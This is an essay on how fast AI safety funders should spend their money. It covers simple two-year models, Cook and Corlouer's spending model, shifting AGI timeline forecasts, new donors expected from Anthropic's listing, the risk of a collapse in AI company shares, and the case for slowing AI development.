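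In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for the summer. By August, UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Losing staff to Resolution may be part of the reason. The institute still has ministers' attention, since the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a senior appointment in September. But a professor who planned to apply in the summer has had to look elsewhere, and the economists and physicists from the first round can't be sure that anyone will pay for their alignment work when their grants end.

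## Whether to spend now or later

A funder could promise researchers a second grant today, or wait until she has seen what they do with the first. If she waits, she can choose better, and she avoids giving too much money to the same few people in one year. But waiting could delay their work, which may be useless if somebody builds a dangerous AI system before they finish it.

### A two-year example

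Suppose x million dollars of spending in a year produces √x units of progress. A funder who spends $100 million this year gets 10 units. If she spends $50 million this year and $50 million next year, she gets 7.07 units each year, or 14.1 in total.

Let p be the chance that the second year's work comes too late to matter. The equal split produces 7.07 + 7.07 × (1 − p) units on average, which is more than 10 if p is below about 59 per cent. She can usually do better by spending more in the first year than in the second.

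| Chance that the second year's work comes too late | Progress if she spends it all in the first year | Progress from an equal split | Best first-year budget | Progress from the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 14.1 | $50m | 14.1 |
| 20% | 10 | 12.7 | $61m | 12.8 |
| 40% | 10 | 11.3 | $74m | 11.7 |
| 60% | 10 | 9.9 | $86m | 10.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 8.5 | $96m | 10.2 |

A short deadline is therefore a reason to spend most of the money early, but not all of it. Even if p is 60 per cent, she should keep $14 million for the second year, because the first few million dollars of any year's budget pay for that year's best projects.

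The 59 per cent threshold depends on how fast returns diminish. If θ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, an equal split beats spending everything at once unless p is above 77 per cent. If θ is 0.7, the threshold is 38 per cent. People who think the field is very short of researchers should therefore be more willing to spread the money out, unless they can use it to train more researchers.

### Work that has to start early

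The example treats each year's work as separate, but some early work makes later work more productive. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) discusses five effects that make the same work worth more at some times than at others.

Nearsightedness favours late work, because distant dangers are hard to foresee and a researcher who studies a system that already exists is less likely to solve the wrong problem. The other four effects favour an early start. A field can change course more easily while it is small. A researcher who improves her skills this year does better work in every later year, and a field that recruits people early has more of them to recruit and teach others. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order. A theory that needs five such steps of six months each will take two and a half years, however many people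 a funder hires.

Ord concluded that, in the decade to 2024, people working on existential risk should do more to set their course, improve themselves and grow, and leave more of the research on particular risks until later. On his schedule, the field should by now be moving towards direct research. It would have more senior researchers to do that research if funders had trained more people in the 2010s.

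He was writing about labour, which can't be saved for later the way money can. Donors who save their money until 2030 will find experienced researchers to fund only if somebody has trained them by then.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how fast funders should spend to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) turn out well. A single funder controls all the money, M. Each year she spends x on research and y on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows at the rate r:

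Ṁ = r × M − x − y

Research accumulates in a stock, R:

Ṙ = x^η × R^α + λ × R

The exponent η (eta) determines how fast returns diminish within a year. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3, so doubling a year's research spending increases that year's new research by only 23 per cent. The exponent α determines whether research becomes cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows, and λ determines whether old results gain or lose value. Influence follows a similar equation with an η of 0.2, and it becomes more expensive as others compete to steer the developers.

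Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l determines how steep the curve is around that point. The best spending plan maximises the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2 per cent a year because other catastrophes could make the work pointless.

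The table shows the approximate share of her capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, given Cook and Corlouer's guesses for the other inputs.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The S-shaped curve explains the column for hard problems. If preparedness is far below S₀, a little extra spending hardly changes the chance of success. A funder with plenty of time should save until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but one with little time has to try to reach it now. For the same reason, a richer funder should spend a larger share of her capital each year.

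Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3 per cent a year, less than any figure in the table. But the best plan was usually only 5 to 15 per cent better than simply spending each year's investment growth. A 40 per cent chance of success under the simpler plan would rise to between 42 and 46 per cent under the best one.

Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the available capital was soon out of date. They counted $32.3 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, according to Forbes on 6 October 2022. FTX collapsed the next month.

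Funders now spend much faster. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion this year, nearly 5 per cent of the $21 billion that Moskovitz and his foundation had in late 2025. If only 15 per cent of that fortune is meant for AI safety, the share Cook and Corlouer assumed for all such donors, $1 billion is about 32 per cent of the AI safety money. The true rate is somewhat lower because other donors also give through Coefficient Giving, but the model still gives little support for the claim that this funder is far too slow.

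### Could very high spending do harm?

When Cook and Corlouer published their results online, one reader thought that lowering the bar for grants so far would clearly be a terrible idea, and wondered which part of the model was wrong. He suggested that very high spending might do harm, for instance by giving effective altruism a reputation for wasting money. Funders might also already be paying for every project that seemed to do more good than harm. The model can't represent either possibility, because its projects get gradually worse but never run out or become harmful.

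This objection is strong against a sudden jump from 3 to 35 per cent but weaker against a planned increase, because funders can pay people to create better projects. Cook and Corlouer noted that slow growth might bring better returns than fast growth, but left this effect out of their model to keep it solvable. The end of the NIH doubling suggests the omission matters.

Another reader, who had modelled the same question as a game between several funders, found mistakes that he thought made the numbers unreliable. He also doubted that the best plan for a single funder would suit a donor who controls only part of the money and has to guess what others will do. Cook accepted the corrections as useful but thought that AI safety funders had similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2022, because the OpenAI Foundation and thousands of Anthropic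 employees are joining them.

### How forecasts have moved

The assumed date of AGI affects the model's results more than most of its equations do. At medium difficulty, moving the median date from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate from 12 to 30 per cent a year. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), forecasters on the website Metaculus then put a 50 per cent chance on AGI by 2041, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had just moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

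Many forecasts are now much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, puts the chance of AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Some people revised their forecasts again in November, after METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI #194*, Zvi reported that in the baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, AI systems now begin improving themselves explosively in 2027. Paul Christiano, who until this year was head of safety at the US government's AI agency, saw a "material risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

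Zvi agreed that 2027 could be the point of no return but thought many people had moved their forecasts too far. He advised readers to prepare both for an upheaval in 2027 and for things still looking mostly normal in 2029. These forecasts are also hard to compare because they are about different events, such as an AI that can do most office jobs, an explosion of self-improvement or a takeover.

A junior researcher who starts in January 2027 and needs four years to become senior will be ready in January 2031. If the June forecast's probability between 2027 and 2034 is spread evenly, there is about a 64 per cent chance that AI able to do most knowledge work will not have arrived by then. Training her is therefore still a reasonable investment, although somebody sure of a catastrophe in 2027 would do better to recruit experienced scientists. The mathematicians' institute that Coefficient Giving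 funds hopes to have hired 10 to 30 people by January and to employ 30 to 100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the field's work as a whole than for any one person's choices. Funders can plan for different dates, with some paying for safeguards that would help next year and others training people for the 2030s.

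### Giving before the new donors arrive

A small donor can't set the field's budget in either year, so her decision depends on how much others will give. Jeff Kaufman (2025) argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that she should give early. Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, normally donates half his income. In December 2025 he considered donating from his savings too, because he expected Anthropic employees to start giving large sums to the causes he supports.

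In Kaufman's example, $100,000 would increase funding by 9 per cent that year but by 1 per cent the next. The earlier gift does nine times as much good if returns are logarithmic, and three times as much if they grow with the square root of funding. Kaufman also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it. An early donor can keep a group running until it has the staff and track record to use a large grant.

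Kaufman noted that Anthropic might fail, the listing might take years, or the employees might prefer other causes. At the time, a prediction market expected a listing in June 2027, seven months later than it happened. Philanthropic spending on AI safety has probably more than tripled since 2025, so a typical dollar given in 2025 did about 3.3 times as much good as one given in 2026 if returns are logarithmic, or 1.8 times as much if they follow a square root.

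The argument is weaker if the new donors would have paid for the same project a year later, because the early gift then only starts the project a year sooner. It also doesn't apply to groups those donors are likely to avoid, such as campaigns to halt AI development, where a dollar may be as useful next year as it is now.

Early giving can also be expensive for people who own shares. *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion, describes an employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS but can't sell her shares. She gives up $25,000 of stock, Anthropic matches it three to one, and another donor pays MATS $100,000 in cash and holds the shares. Anthropic was worth 25 times as much at its November listing, so those shares would have been worth up to $2.5 million, depending on how much the issue of new shares had diluted them. MATS would have needed to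 make very good use of the early $100,000 to match that. But nobody could have counted on such a rise, and Anthropic's value can't keep growing at that rate for long.

Large funders can prepare for new donors too. Coefficient Giving describes its increased spending on global health as a temporary surge, meant to smooth out funding and build organisations that can use the coming money well. Such preparation may matter more in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to deploy because there are so few grantmakers, so some of it will be spent late even if its donors want it spent sooner.

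### If AI companies' shares collapse

*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) opens with the question of how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, a co-founder of the grant platform Manifund, wrote the questions in October for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Both estimates are guesses, but an 80 per cent fall would reduce the founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion.

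Nearly all the large donors could lose money at once. Austin Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI investments. According to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, so they no longer profit from it personally. The stake's value still depends on Anthropic's share price. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value.

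Another commenter suggested that this might be fine, because funding would matter much less after a crash. If the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and researchers would have more time. Donors would therefore have the most money when the danger was closest.

But a crash wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress. Austin Chen gives the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. Competition could also drive prices so low that the companies lost most of their profits while their models kept improving. In either case, there would be less money for reducing the danger from AI, even though the danger remained.

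A crash would not undo donations already made. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned shares, unlike some FTX grants, couldn't be clawed back. This favours giving early, but a donor who fears a crash can also sell her shares and hold cash. If AI were still dangerous after a crash, that cash would be unusually valuable, because good teams would be losing their funding, as they did after FTX collapsed. Anthropic employees who can't sell until spring 2027 don't yet have the option of holding cash instead.

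### When research gets cheaper

Waiting looks better if AI agents keep improving. In the two-year example, with a 50 per cent chance that the second year's work comes too late, the funder should spend $80 million in the first year if a dollar buys the same amount of work in both years. If the second year's agents let each dollar buy four times as much work, she should spend only $50 million in the first year and save the other $50 million for the second.

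This is a strong argument for delaying purchases of AI labour, especially for work that a program can score, but a weak one for delaying other spending, because a funder can't hire senior researchers at short notice. In Gan's model, it is also better to give safety research its extra computing power early.

Cook and Corlouer also modelled last-minute spending, in which the funder may get a "fire alarm" warning that AGI is close. If she could then spend 10 per cent of her money over six months, the result improved by 36 per cent. If she could spend 20 per cent over a year, it improved by 56 per cent. They were surprised to find that the prospect of an alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand. These figures deserve little weight, because their critic thought they had miscalculated the value of spending after the alarm, among other things. There may also be no alarm, or funders may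 argue about it until it is too late to act.

### Buying more time

All these calculations take the pace of AI development as given, but governments and companies could slow it down. Christiano argues, in lectures introduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later if necessary. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes a similar proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to pace improvements so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

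More time would help a lot in a field whose slowest step is training researchers. If a slowdown reduced the chance that the second year's work came too late from 60 to 20 per cent, the funder with $100 million would get 12.8 units of progress instead of 10.8. Without the slowdown, she would need another $41 million to make the same progress. A slowdown would also make training a better investment, since more of the people who start in 2027 would finish in time.

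Donors can't yet plan on a slowdown. California's governor is considering a special session of the legislature on AI, but Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* notes that a cap on the speed of automated AI research is listed only as a vague possibility. A slowdown could also lower the value of AI companies' shares, leaving alignment researchers with more time but less money. The funder in the example would still benefit from a slowdown as long as she lost less than about 29 per cent of her budget.
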